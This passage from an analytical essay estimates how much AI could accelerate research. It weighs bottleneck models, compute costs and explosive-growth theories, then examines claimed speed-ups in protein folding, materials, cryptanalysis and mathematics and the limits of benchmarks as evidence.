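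Under this formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, enough extra thinking can always compensate for a shortage of laboratories, however severe. With the same laboratories and instruments, ten times as much thinking makes research effort five times as large, and a million times as much makes it 16,000 times as large.

Suppose instead that each project needs fixed amounts of thinking and laboratory work, which take 70% and 30% of the time. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, the laboratory work would still take 30% of the original time, so research effort could rise at most 3.3-fold, no matter how many copies were running. Under the idea production function, a decade at that maximum would produce roughly 19 years of progress.

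| How thinking and laboratory work combine | Largest possible rise in research effort | Progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking can replace laboratory work (Cobb-Douglas) | no limit | a century if cognitive effort rises 74,000-fold |
| Each project needs fixed amounts of both | 3.3-fold | about 19 years |

The real relationship probably lies between these extremes and differs by field. A mathematician needs almost no equipment, while a drug trial can't finish until researchers know what happened to the patients.

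MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies to the objection. First, slow fields need not hold back average progress, because mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance enough to make up for a standstill elsewhere. Second, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most informative experiments, reusing old data and simulating what laboratories now test. Third, AI researchers would have advantages over people, such as expertise in many fields at once and training for a single purpose.

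The reply about better experiments, which treats a project's need for laboratory work as variable, is the most persuasive because planning and analysis are often poor when expert time is scarce. The reply about averages is weaker, as MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede in a footnote. A sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, so rapid progress in some fields may add less to overall productivity than a simple average suggests.

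Another footnote tests a case in which some research has to happen in sequence. As the number of AI researchers grows, they run out of tasks they can do in parallel, and each further doubling of their number adds the same amount to the pace of progress. After a ten-million-fold increase, technology would be growing by 19.6% a year, about 13 times the 1.5% that MacAskill and Moorhouse use as the normal rate. They say that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

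The 19.6% growth rate applies only at the end of the decade, which weakens the argument. If AI research effort grew steadily until then, the average growth rate would be about 10.6% a year, or seven times the normal rate. That would produce around 70 years of progress in a decade, even if new ideas did not become harder to find.

### Growth that depends on spending

Part of the growth in hardware comes from rising investment, which can't keep rising at its present pace for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year. If that kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach $2.6 trillion in three years and $10 trillion in four, roughly a third of the present US economy.

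Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that each year better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar and better algorithms make running a model at least three times as efficient. They calculate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload would therefore fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, about a millionth as much.

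A million-fold increase is well above the 2,560-fold rise that the idea production function requires, and above the 74,000-fold rise needed if laboratories don't grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario also needs less investment than the present trend. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year per dollar, doubling the hardware each year takes spending growth of 33% a year, or about 18-fold over the decade. Quadrupling it each year would take far more.

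The weaker point is the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if computing power grew more slowly. Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. It links this to the use of coding agents, but notes that its computing power has also grown significantly. The effects of agents and computing power are difficult to separate while both are growing, so nobody can say how much algorithmic progress would continue if spending were frozen.

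Running AI researchers is also expensive currently. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000, about a skilled employee's salary. By November, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. The price of a given level of ability should fall, but so far researchers have used more AI as it improved.

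### Economists' models of explosive growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat parity as the point where growth takes off. Some economic models suggest that growth could accelerate much earlier, because AI can help produce more AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe several such feedback loops in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. AI workers raise output, companies invest some of the extra output in chips, and the chips run more AI workers. AI also helps researchers design better algorithms and hardware.

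A loop of this kind doesn't always lead to lasting acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which Xerox released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier. This feedback was far too weak to cause rapid progress in photocopiers. For progress to keep accelerating, a doubling of research effort must at least double what the research improves, and this must happen many times over.

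Davidson and colleagues work out a similar condition for the whole economy. Growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Whether this happens depends on labour's share of income, on how quickly returns to research diminish in areas such as algorithms and hardware, and on the share of tasks that AI performs. Using estimates from Bloom and colleagues, among others, they find that:

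- AI would need to automate only 13% of tasks in every sector for explosive growth.
- Automating 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate.
- Automating a task in hardware research would have about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly.

A threshold of 13% is hard to reconcile with a parity condition under which AI must do nearly all research. The difference comes from the same assumption as in the laboratory example. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which enough work on automated tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. If AI did 13% of equally important tasks and its effort on them rose a million-fold, total output would rise about sixfold. If every project instead needed fixed amounts of each task, total output could rise by at most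 15%.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their formula rules out such bottlenecks, which they consider an important feature of the economics of AI. They cite a 2026 paper by the economists Jones and Tonetti, in which each additional AI worker adds less once the automated tasks no longer hold back production, so growth eventually trails off. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI can keep taking over new tasks and, if it does so fast enough, remove old bottlenecks before they slow growth.

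The outcome then depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks disappear, which the growth rate of the AI population can't determine. OpenAI's success rates are closer to the relevant measure, especially those for the kinds of work agents do worst.

Davidson and colleagues calculate that an economy just above the threshold might still take many decades to reach extreme growth rates. In another rough calculation, which leaves out bottlenecks, the model's growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and a small fraction of the work elsewhere.

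## Counting AI results against the human record in one field

Writers who compare research output, rather than numbers of AI copies and human researchers, usually choose one field. Some multiply the number of AI results by the time a person would have needed for each. Others count how many results the field produced per year before and after AI became good at it. The first method has produced the largest claims, including a billion years of work in a single year. The second gives smaller ratios, but it compares AI with what people actually achieved.

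### AlphaFold's billion years

According to the University of Cambridge, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold's predictions as "kind of like a billion years of PhD time done in one year". AlphaFold predicted about 200 million protein structures, so a billion years works out to five years per structure, roughly the length of a doctorate.

Other estimates are much lower. Fortune (2020) cites University of Toronto researchers who estimate that finding one structure by X-ray crystallography, the main experimental method, takes about 12 months and costs about $120,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 300 billion hours works out to 1,500 hours per structure.

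| Estimate | Time per structure | Total for 200 million structures |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 5 years | 1 billion years |
| Toronto researchers, cited by Fortune | 1 year | 200 million years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 9 months of full-time work | 150 million years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse also write, more loosely, of "millions" of researcher-years, while Google DeepMind (2025) now uses "hundreds of millions of years". All the estimates use the same number of structures, so they differ only in the time assumed per structure. The five-year figure is calendar time for a student who also has to learn the methods and may fail several times. The 1,500-hour figure looks more like working time on a project that goes well. When Google DeepMind (2022) released the structures, it said that finding one used to take "many months or years", which fits every row of the table.

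Even the lowest total counts each protein as a separate project. Many of the 200 million are versions of the same protein in different species, and a researcher who knows the shape of one version can often infer much of the shape of another.

A prediction cannot always replace an experiment. A chemist who needs to know exactly how a drug sits in a protein will usually want to check in the laboratory. AlphaFold also learned from structures that experimenters had already found. Fortune reports that there were fewer than 200,000 of these, so if each took a year, the predictions depend on up to 200,000 years of human work.

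Cost alone would have kept people from ever determining most of these structures by experiment. At $120,000 each, 200 million structures would cost $24 trillion, about four-fifths of US annual GDP. By 2020, experimenters had determined the structures of about 0.1% of known proteins, while biologists were discovering some 30 million new proteins a year.

The time saved therefore depends on how many of the structures somebody needed. Hassabis says two million researchers use AlphaFold. If it has spared each of them one year of laboratory work, it has saved two million researcher-years. That would be an enormous contribution to biology, but it is a five-hundredth of the billion. Both numbers describe how quickly AlphaFold does a task rather than a rate of improvement.

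### GNoME's 800 years

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a system that predicts which crystals would be stable, had found 2.2 million new ones, which the company described as "800 years' worth of knowledge". That is 2,750 crystals a year, or about 11 every working day. No single researcher finds that many, so the 800 years must be years of a whole field's output. The years in the AlphaFold claim are years of one person's time, so the two figures cannot be compared.

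The 800 years also depend on what counts as a discovery. Aykol (2024), in slides for Google DeepMind, lists three quantities:

| What one counts | Number | Equivalent at 2,750 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals stable relative to an existing database | 2.2 million | 800 years |
| New stable inorganic materials | over 400,000 | about 145 years |
| Crystals that laboratories had already made | 736 | about 3 months |

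The number drops so much between the first two rows because many of the 2.2 million crystals would turn into others on the same list. A fair comparison would apply the same test to the earlier record as to GNoME's results, which would also change the figure of 2,750 a year.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) disputed the claim after examining a random sample of the roughly 380,000 structures that Google DeepMind had released. 404 Media reports that none of the sampled structures met their test of being credible, useful and novel, although they expected the full list to contain some strikingly novel compounds. They also objected to the word "materials". The Stack quotes them as saying that the compositions "cannot yet be regarded as materials" because nobody had shown that any of them had a function.

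It is harsh to demand that the compounds be useful, since most compounds chemists make have no use at first. The complaints about credibility and novelty weaken the 800-year figure more, because it counts every entry as one unit of new knowledge. If a large share of the entries are minor variations on known compounds, the list contains far less knowledge than its length suggests.

Later work has used GNoME as a source of leads. Aykol cites a 2024 study in which Miura and colleagues used GNoME's stability predictions to help make new chlorides. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that predictions cannot become real materials without deep chemical insight, because data in the field are too scarce and synthesis is too complex.

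### Sixty hours against two years

In cryptography, people did attempt the same task as the AI. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers should be unable to forge. Claude found the attack in 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

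The 60 hours are the time Claude ran, while the two years are the period in which experts could have looked at HAWK. The ratio between them, about 290 (17,500 hours to 60), therefore does not show how much faster Claude was. The experts had other candidates to review and other jobs to do. Claude needed about an eighth of their time if they spent 500 hours on HAWK altogether, but less than a six-hundredth if ten people worked on it full time for two years, a total of 40,000 hours. Since the experts did not find the attack, even the correct total would only be a minimum for how long people would have taken.

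Claude also had help, since it could draw on whatever the reviewers had published and, as Willison (2026) notes, its prompts told it not to look for "low hanging fruit". He puts the cost of the work at $100,000 in tokens, which might pay a specialist for half a year. Measured by cost rather than time, Claude's lead over the reviewers is therefore much smaller, and it could disappear if few of them spent much time on HAWK.

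*Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the cryptographer Matthew Green tried to estimate the missing human figure for whole families of problems. Green had AI models sort about 16,000 candidate papers and convert the relevant ones into years of research time, using a map of who wrote what. The estimate leaves out failed attempts that never became papers and secret work by intelligence agencies. It may also substantially overstate the time spent on the papers it includes. A similar estimate for HAWK alone would be rough, but it would at least let readers compare human and AI work in hours.

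Clock time can also mislead in the other direction. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) links to its earlier report that 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems in 88 hours. This was the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. If all the agents ran the whole time, they used 880,000 agent-hours, which is as many hours as a person working 2,000 hours a year would work in 440 years.

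### Solved problems in mathematics

AI and human results can be compared by number per year, without converting them into human hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) counts how many of the most-discussed open problems in mathematics have been solved. It ranks problems by how often papers mention them in titles and abstracts, using zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature.

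Of the top 100 problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four, set in 1984 and matched in 2008. Solving 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times that record. It is also more than 68 times the average rate from 1992 to 2025, which was below 0.94 a year.

Binder also compares the recent rate with the longer record since 1975:

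| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Ratio of yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 |

In about half a year, 95 of the 300 problems were solved, compared with 177 in the previous 51 years. At the old rate, solving 95 would have taken 27 years.

The ratio for the top ten is based on very few problems. With three recent solutions instead of five, it would have been 58. Binder suggests that the high figure may reflect luck or the extra effort that AI companies put into famous problems. The 16-fold figure is weak for a different reason: it compares an exceptional half-year with whole calendar years. If all four solutions of 1984 came within six months, the best human half-year also had a rate of eight a year, and the ratio is only eight. This problem barely affects the comparison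 with the average, where the ratio stays around 50 across the larger groups.

Binder's count of recent solutions includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, and in some cases the human and AI contributions are hard to separate. For example, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November while working with internal Claude models. The count therefore compares mathematics before and after strong AI, rather than measuring what AI contributed on its own.

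#### Ranking and dating the problems

Mentions measure attention, so a problem in a crowded field will outrank a deeper one that only a few specialists study. This would matter a lot if AI solved only popular problems or only neglected ones, but in Binder's data the rate at which problems are solved depends little on rank, for people or for AI.

Dates cause more trouble, because a problem can count as solved when someone announces a proof, when a journal publishes it or when specialists agree that it works, and these events may be years apart. Binder's recent total includes proofs that mathematicians are still checking, though Binder notes that the overall picture would hold even if several failed. Dating the older solutions differently would move some of them to another year, which could slightly change the record of four a year but would barely affect an average over 34 years.

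Counting an old solution as new because it was noticed late is a more serious error. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website on which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. A yearly count would have credited that period with progress made in earlier ones. In October 2025, OpenAI announced solutions to ten Erdős problems. Binder recalls that these problems were so obscure that few people had realised the literature already contained answers. The same mistake is much less likely with the 100 most-discussed problems, because so many people watch them.

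Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* is a stricter record for theoretical computer science. They list problems that were open on 1 January 2026, estimate the probability that each now has a public solution, and note the earliest public date they can find.

### OpenAI's October release and the failed attempts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the company's largest set of results so far. An internal model had produced 372 results, which OpenAI published in 722 papers. TechSpot reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

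Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release four days later. From their percentages one can work out what happened to the 4,000:

| Outcome | Approximate number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 234 | 6% |
| Solution of special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 38 | 1% |
| No published result | 3,628 | 91% |

Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by the time Leech and colleagues wrote, and Leech and colleagues call this normal for mathematics at this level.

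Some of the results are very important. The model proved that the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a narrowing sliver of that region. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University quoted by TechSpot, wrote that for a human this would have meant "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour for mathematicians under 40.

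A count doesn't show how much each result achieves. It would add one for the October theorem and one for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The hypothesis, that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, would lower this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10²⁴, that would reduce the limit from about 10²¹ to about 10¹², a factor of a billion.

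#### Selection

Outsiders could not judge the model's success rate from OpenAI's earlier announcements. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison reported OpenAI's claim that each had cost less than $2,000, and pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

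Understanding AI published a guess that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. At that rate, ten successes would have taken at least 200 to 1,000 attempts. If each failure also cost $2,000, the average cost per success, including failures, was at least $40,000 to $200,000.

The October release included the number of attempts, which makes the same calculation more reliable. OpenAI estimated that an average result took computation equal to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. If failed attempts took as much computation as successful ones, the company used about 32 hours per result and 51 hours per full solution. Both figures are still very low for problems that specialists had left open.

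Success rates depend on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues compare the October rate of about 9% with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A different set of problems could explain the lower rate even if the model had not become worse.

Binder's list largely avoids the selection objection because its ranking depends on what mathematicians wrote about, and the two-thirds of the top 100 that remain open still count in the total. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) provides a check using a quite different ranking. Several AI models compare pairs of problems by importance, and a statistical model combines their answers. Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes proofs of 90 of these 500. This ranking therefore also shows an exceptional burst of solutions, although it can list a problem and a special case of it separately, so one proof may count twice.

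The cleanest design fixes the problems and the budget in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced such a benchmark in September. AI systems have a fixed budget to prove or disprove each of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August. Companies can still spend more outside the benchmark. Binder estimates that the Navier–Stokes solution cost about $2.7 million in computation, compared with an average of $110 for nine other problems.

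#### What the two methods say about the same results

The October release also shows how much counting solutions can differ from multiplying them by the time each would take a person. Binder assumes each solution would take at least as long as an average mathematics paper, about 0.37 years of full-time research. At that rate, the 234 full solutions would take one mathematician 87 years. If each took seven years, as Fermat's last theorem took Andrew Wiles, the total would be about 1,640 years.

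A large university department does eighty-seven years of work in one year, but counted against the record of famous problems, the results of 2026 amount to decades of progress by the entire field. The two figures differ so much because mathematicians spend little of their time solving famous problems. They also teach, write ordinary papers and make attempts that fail. Multiplying the number of successes by the length of a successful attempt leaves the failures out of the human total, just as averaging over AI's successes leaves out its failures. The yearly count includes the human failures because it measures what the whole profession solved in all the time it had.

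### The share of counterexamples

The results would count for less if AI solved only a special kind of problem. A claim about all whole numbers is false if it fails for a single number. A computer can search for such a counterexample very quickly, and anyone can check it, so some mathematicians suspected in the summer of 2026 that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

The evidence no longer supports them. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results in Binder's top 300 and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up about a third of each group. The share of counterexamples is similar in the October release, at 78 of 372 results (21%).

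AI's successes have also spread across mathematics. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* still described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes and discussed what made those questions unusual. The October release covered most broad areas of mathematics.

### A finite stock of problems

AI cannot solve 64 problems a year from a list of 100 for long. If it kept solving 32% of whatever remained of today's top 100 every six months, it would solve 54 problems in the first year, 25 in the second and 11 in the third. The yearly number would fall by more than half each year even though AI had become no worse at mathematics.

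Other problems would move up to fill the gaps in the ranking, and people would pose new ones. But in the long run, nobody can solve problems faster than they are posed. Much of the present burst comes from applying a new method to a backlog that built up over decades, so the burst is a poor basis for projecting a yearly rate.

The backlog affects the comparison in two opposite ways. Nobody who tried had solved the problems still open in May 2026, so AI started with a harder set than earlier mathematicians did, which makes its record more impressive. But problems that are hard for people may be fairly easy for a system that can draw on the whole literature and do long calculations without fatigue. AI may have started with the problems that suit it best, in which case it will solve the rest more slowly. Better models would have the opposite effect, and half a year of data can't show which effect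 is stronger.

Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that good open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it with AI before the original project has time to develop. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, which would shrink the supply of new problems as demand for them grows.

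Binder suggests that whole areas of mathematics may become inactive, as invariant theory did after David Hilbert solved its main problems in the late nineteenth century. Bloom was more hopeful. He collected Erdős problems because he expected modern methods to solve the obscure ones and leave a core that marks the limits of what mathematicians know.

### From a proof to its absorption

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they may learn little about that from a proof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes *Scientific American*'s expectation that mathematicians will need months to work through the October release and find out how many of the proofs contain new ideas. One of the 722 papers, on the zeta function, has 199 pages. If a specialist needed one month for each paper, reading them all would take about 60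 years of full-time work, and only a few people could read any given paper properly.

Readers also have little information beyond the papers. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results and kept the model private. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of leading mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped assemble, asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, arguing that it needs such tests to develop better tools for science. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research.

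In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), head of the French Mathematical Society, puts part of the blame on mathematicians. Gallagher argues that the profession had long rewarded productivity and reputation over the substance of the work, with ever larger prizes and a frantic race to publish. Counting solved problems measures progress by a standard the profession had adopted before AI systems met it.

If mathematical progress means an increase in what people understand, the speed-up is smaller than 50-fold, and nobody has measured it. Human reading speed has not increased, though OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the major results, which may help people understand them.

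Theorems are also useful for proving other theorems, however, as well as for helping people understand mathematics. Four other papers in the October release cite the new result on the zeta function. Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and its proof uses two other new theorems from the release. AI can evidently build on AI's proofs before most mathematicians have read them, so slow reading by people delays some kinds of progress more than others.

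### Why mathematics suits AI

Mathematics has a combination of features that few other fields share. A computer can check a finished proof with certainty once a person or an AI system has translated it into a formal language such as Lean. Binder estimates that the translation cost an average of $940 in computation across 49 problems. That is more than the $110 for finding the solutions in the smaller sample, but a small fraction of what a specialist's time would cost. Reliable checking also gives developers a clear reward signal for training.

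OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and get nothing publishable from 91% of them because a failed attempt used up only computing time. A laboratory that worked this way would soon run out of money.

Mathematicians had also done much of the preparation, spending decades finding good questions, stating them precisely and publishing them. A list of open problems contains the results of this work but doesn't count it as human progress. No comparable list shows how fast AI invents definitions, builds theories or finds questions worth asking, which are also a large part of mathematics. The 50-fold ratio applies only to answering questions that somebody has already posed.

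Cryptanalysis has similar advantages, since specialists can check a proposed attack much faster than they can find one. HAWK's designers, for example, withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published its attack. Similar speed-ups are therefore plausible in cryptanalysis and in parts of computer science.

Materials science has no quick way to check AI results. Laboratories had made 736 of the more than 400,000 stable crystals GNoME predicted, or about 0.2%, without its help. Drawing on long conversations with biologists, Auffinger (2026) writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* that the intuition behind a new experiment seems like witchcraft to a mathematician. No program can confirm such an intuition in seconds, so a similar surge of AI ideas in fields that need experiments would first create a long backlog of laboratory work.

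## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

Like the open problems in mathematics, most benchmark tasks are precisely stated and have answers that are easy to check, because researchers have to score thousands of answers cheaply. The main objection to relative-speed comparisons starts from there:

1. AI's test scores rise very fast.
2. The tests contain mostly tasks that are short, well specified and easy to score.
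3. Most work is longer, vaguer and harder to judge.
4. The speed at which test scores rise therefore doesn't show how fast AI's general ability is growing.

The premises are largely true, but critics draw stronger or weaker conclusions from them. Some say that gains on narrow tests are no evidence about other work, others say that test scores overstate what AI can do today, and others say that the scores misstate how fast AI is improving. As with the errors in METR's task lengths, overstating AI's current ability does not necessarily distort a comparison of speeds.

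### How scores come to exceed ability

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers have ended up in a model's training data. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and it passes if its repair satisfies automatic checks. For a time this was the standard test of AI programming, and Margondai and colleagues report that scores on the wider SWE-bench rose by 67 points in one year. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure, because some of the problems had been in models' training data and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

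These two faults push scores in opposite directions, but together they make the highest scores the least trustworthy. If a check rejects correct repairs, a model can pass it most easily by reproducing a memorized copy of the repair the project adopted. MMLU has a similar problem, since about 6.5% of its questions have errors in the answer key. A model that answered every question correctly would score roughly 93.5%, and one that scored much higher would have to be matching some of the key's wrong answers.

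There is also direct evidence of memorisation. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which models saw only the text of a bug report and had to name the file that contained the bug. The models succeeded far more often with projects in SWE-bench than with other projects.

Private code avoids this problem. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used code licensed from companies, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. But the test has only ten tasks, so each one accounts for ten percentage points, and the tasks may also be harder than those in SWE-bench.

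Another way to check for contamination is to repeat a test with new material. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a check with the strategy game Slay the Spire. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Because the game is nearly ten years old and the models' training data contains a lot about it, Epoch AI also tested them on its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs in the sequel and 17% in the original. The sequel's highest difficulty is easier, so these figures don't show better play, but they make it unlikely that the models were relying only on training data about the original. Top human players still win about 95% of runs in the sequel and 85% in the original.

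Tuning to a test, by training on tasks that closely resemble it, is harder to detect than contamination. Mercor, a company that sells tests and training data to AI developers, provides some evidence from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Mercor wrote additional tasks for GDPval and compared models' scores on the public and the new ones:

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Difference in points |
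|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The new tasks may simply be harder, which would explain why every model did worse on them. But that would not so easily explain why Fable 5 scored lowest of the five models on the public tasks and highest on the new ones. Tuning models to the public tasks would explain this if Fable 5's developer had done less of it than the others.

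The same figures suggest that tuning can make progress look slower. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the score rose by 1.1 points on the public tasks but by 4 points on the new ones. Once models score around 85% on a test, partly through tuning, real improvements have little room to raise the score. In the years when developers are still learning to tune for a test, scores instead rise faster than ability.

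A test with secret questions and perfect scoring can still have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Margondai and colleagues cite a large 2025 review which found that nearly all benchmarks were weak either in how they defined the ability or in how well their tasks represented it. SWE-bench, for instance, measures whether a model can repair a bug that somebody has already noticed and described. A programmer also has to find out what a customer wants, decide which bugs can wait and write code that colleagues will understand later.

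Weak construct validity threatens speed comparisons more than contamination does. If AI improves at repairing bugs ten times as fast as it improves at understanding customers, an uncontaminated test of bug repair will accurately measure progress in bug repair but not in programming as a whole.

### Reliability and the jagged frontier

A single score also does not show how often a model fails at something it can usually do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar versions. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right all 16 times if it answered each of the four versions in a group four times.

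| Model | Correct on one try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, the model would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time. It does much better because most of its mistakes fall on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model never answers correctly and half from questions it gets right only some of the time.

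The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are on ordinary simple questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Human testers answered 90.8% correctly on one try, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only groups whose original question at least three out of four testers could solve. All four testers were right on only 63% of those originals. No tester answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

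Reliability is improving about as fast as accuracy. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers on one try roughly halved, from 14.3% to 6.6%, as did the share of groups without a perfect record, from 50.3% to 26.3%. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, reliability improved faster than accuracy. METR found something similar for its 50% and 80% time horizons.

The human testers did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematical and logical ones, and the models did the reverse. Misread images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for this pattern, in which AI exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that look no harder.

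Kelly and colleagues also found one reason abilities may improve at different speeds. When they let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its 16-out-of-16 score rose by 42 points on mathematical questions but only three on visual ones. Improving models by letting them reason longer will therefore widen the gap between mathematical and visual ability.

The frontier of what AI can do also moves, sometimes quickly. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models were useful in areas such as optimisation but "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory. He rated the open problems they had solved at about the level of a school competition. By November, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in number theory. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is still well behind people in important parts of many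 tasks, but that the gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

Because of this unevenness, the measured speed of AI progress depends on which tasks one counts. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the ECI, Epoch AI's composite index, by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on their 206 tasks but did badly in software engineering. They chose eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and trading, and left out government and real estate. A set of tasks that matched the whole economy might have ranked the models differently.

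### Tests against real work

METR's 2025 trial was for a long time the strongest evidence that test scores don't carry over to real work. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it, but afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

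The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is now out of date. In a second trial, which METR began later that year, developers who had also taken part in the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the comparison left out the tasks where AI was most useful. Many developers had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

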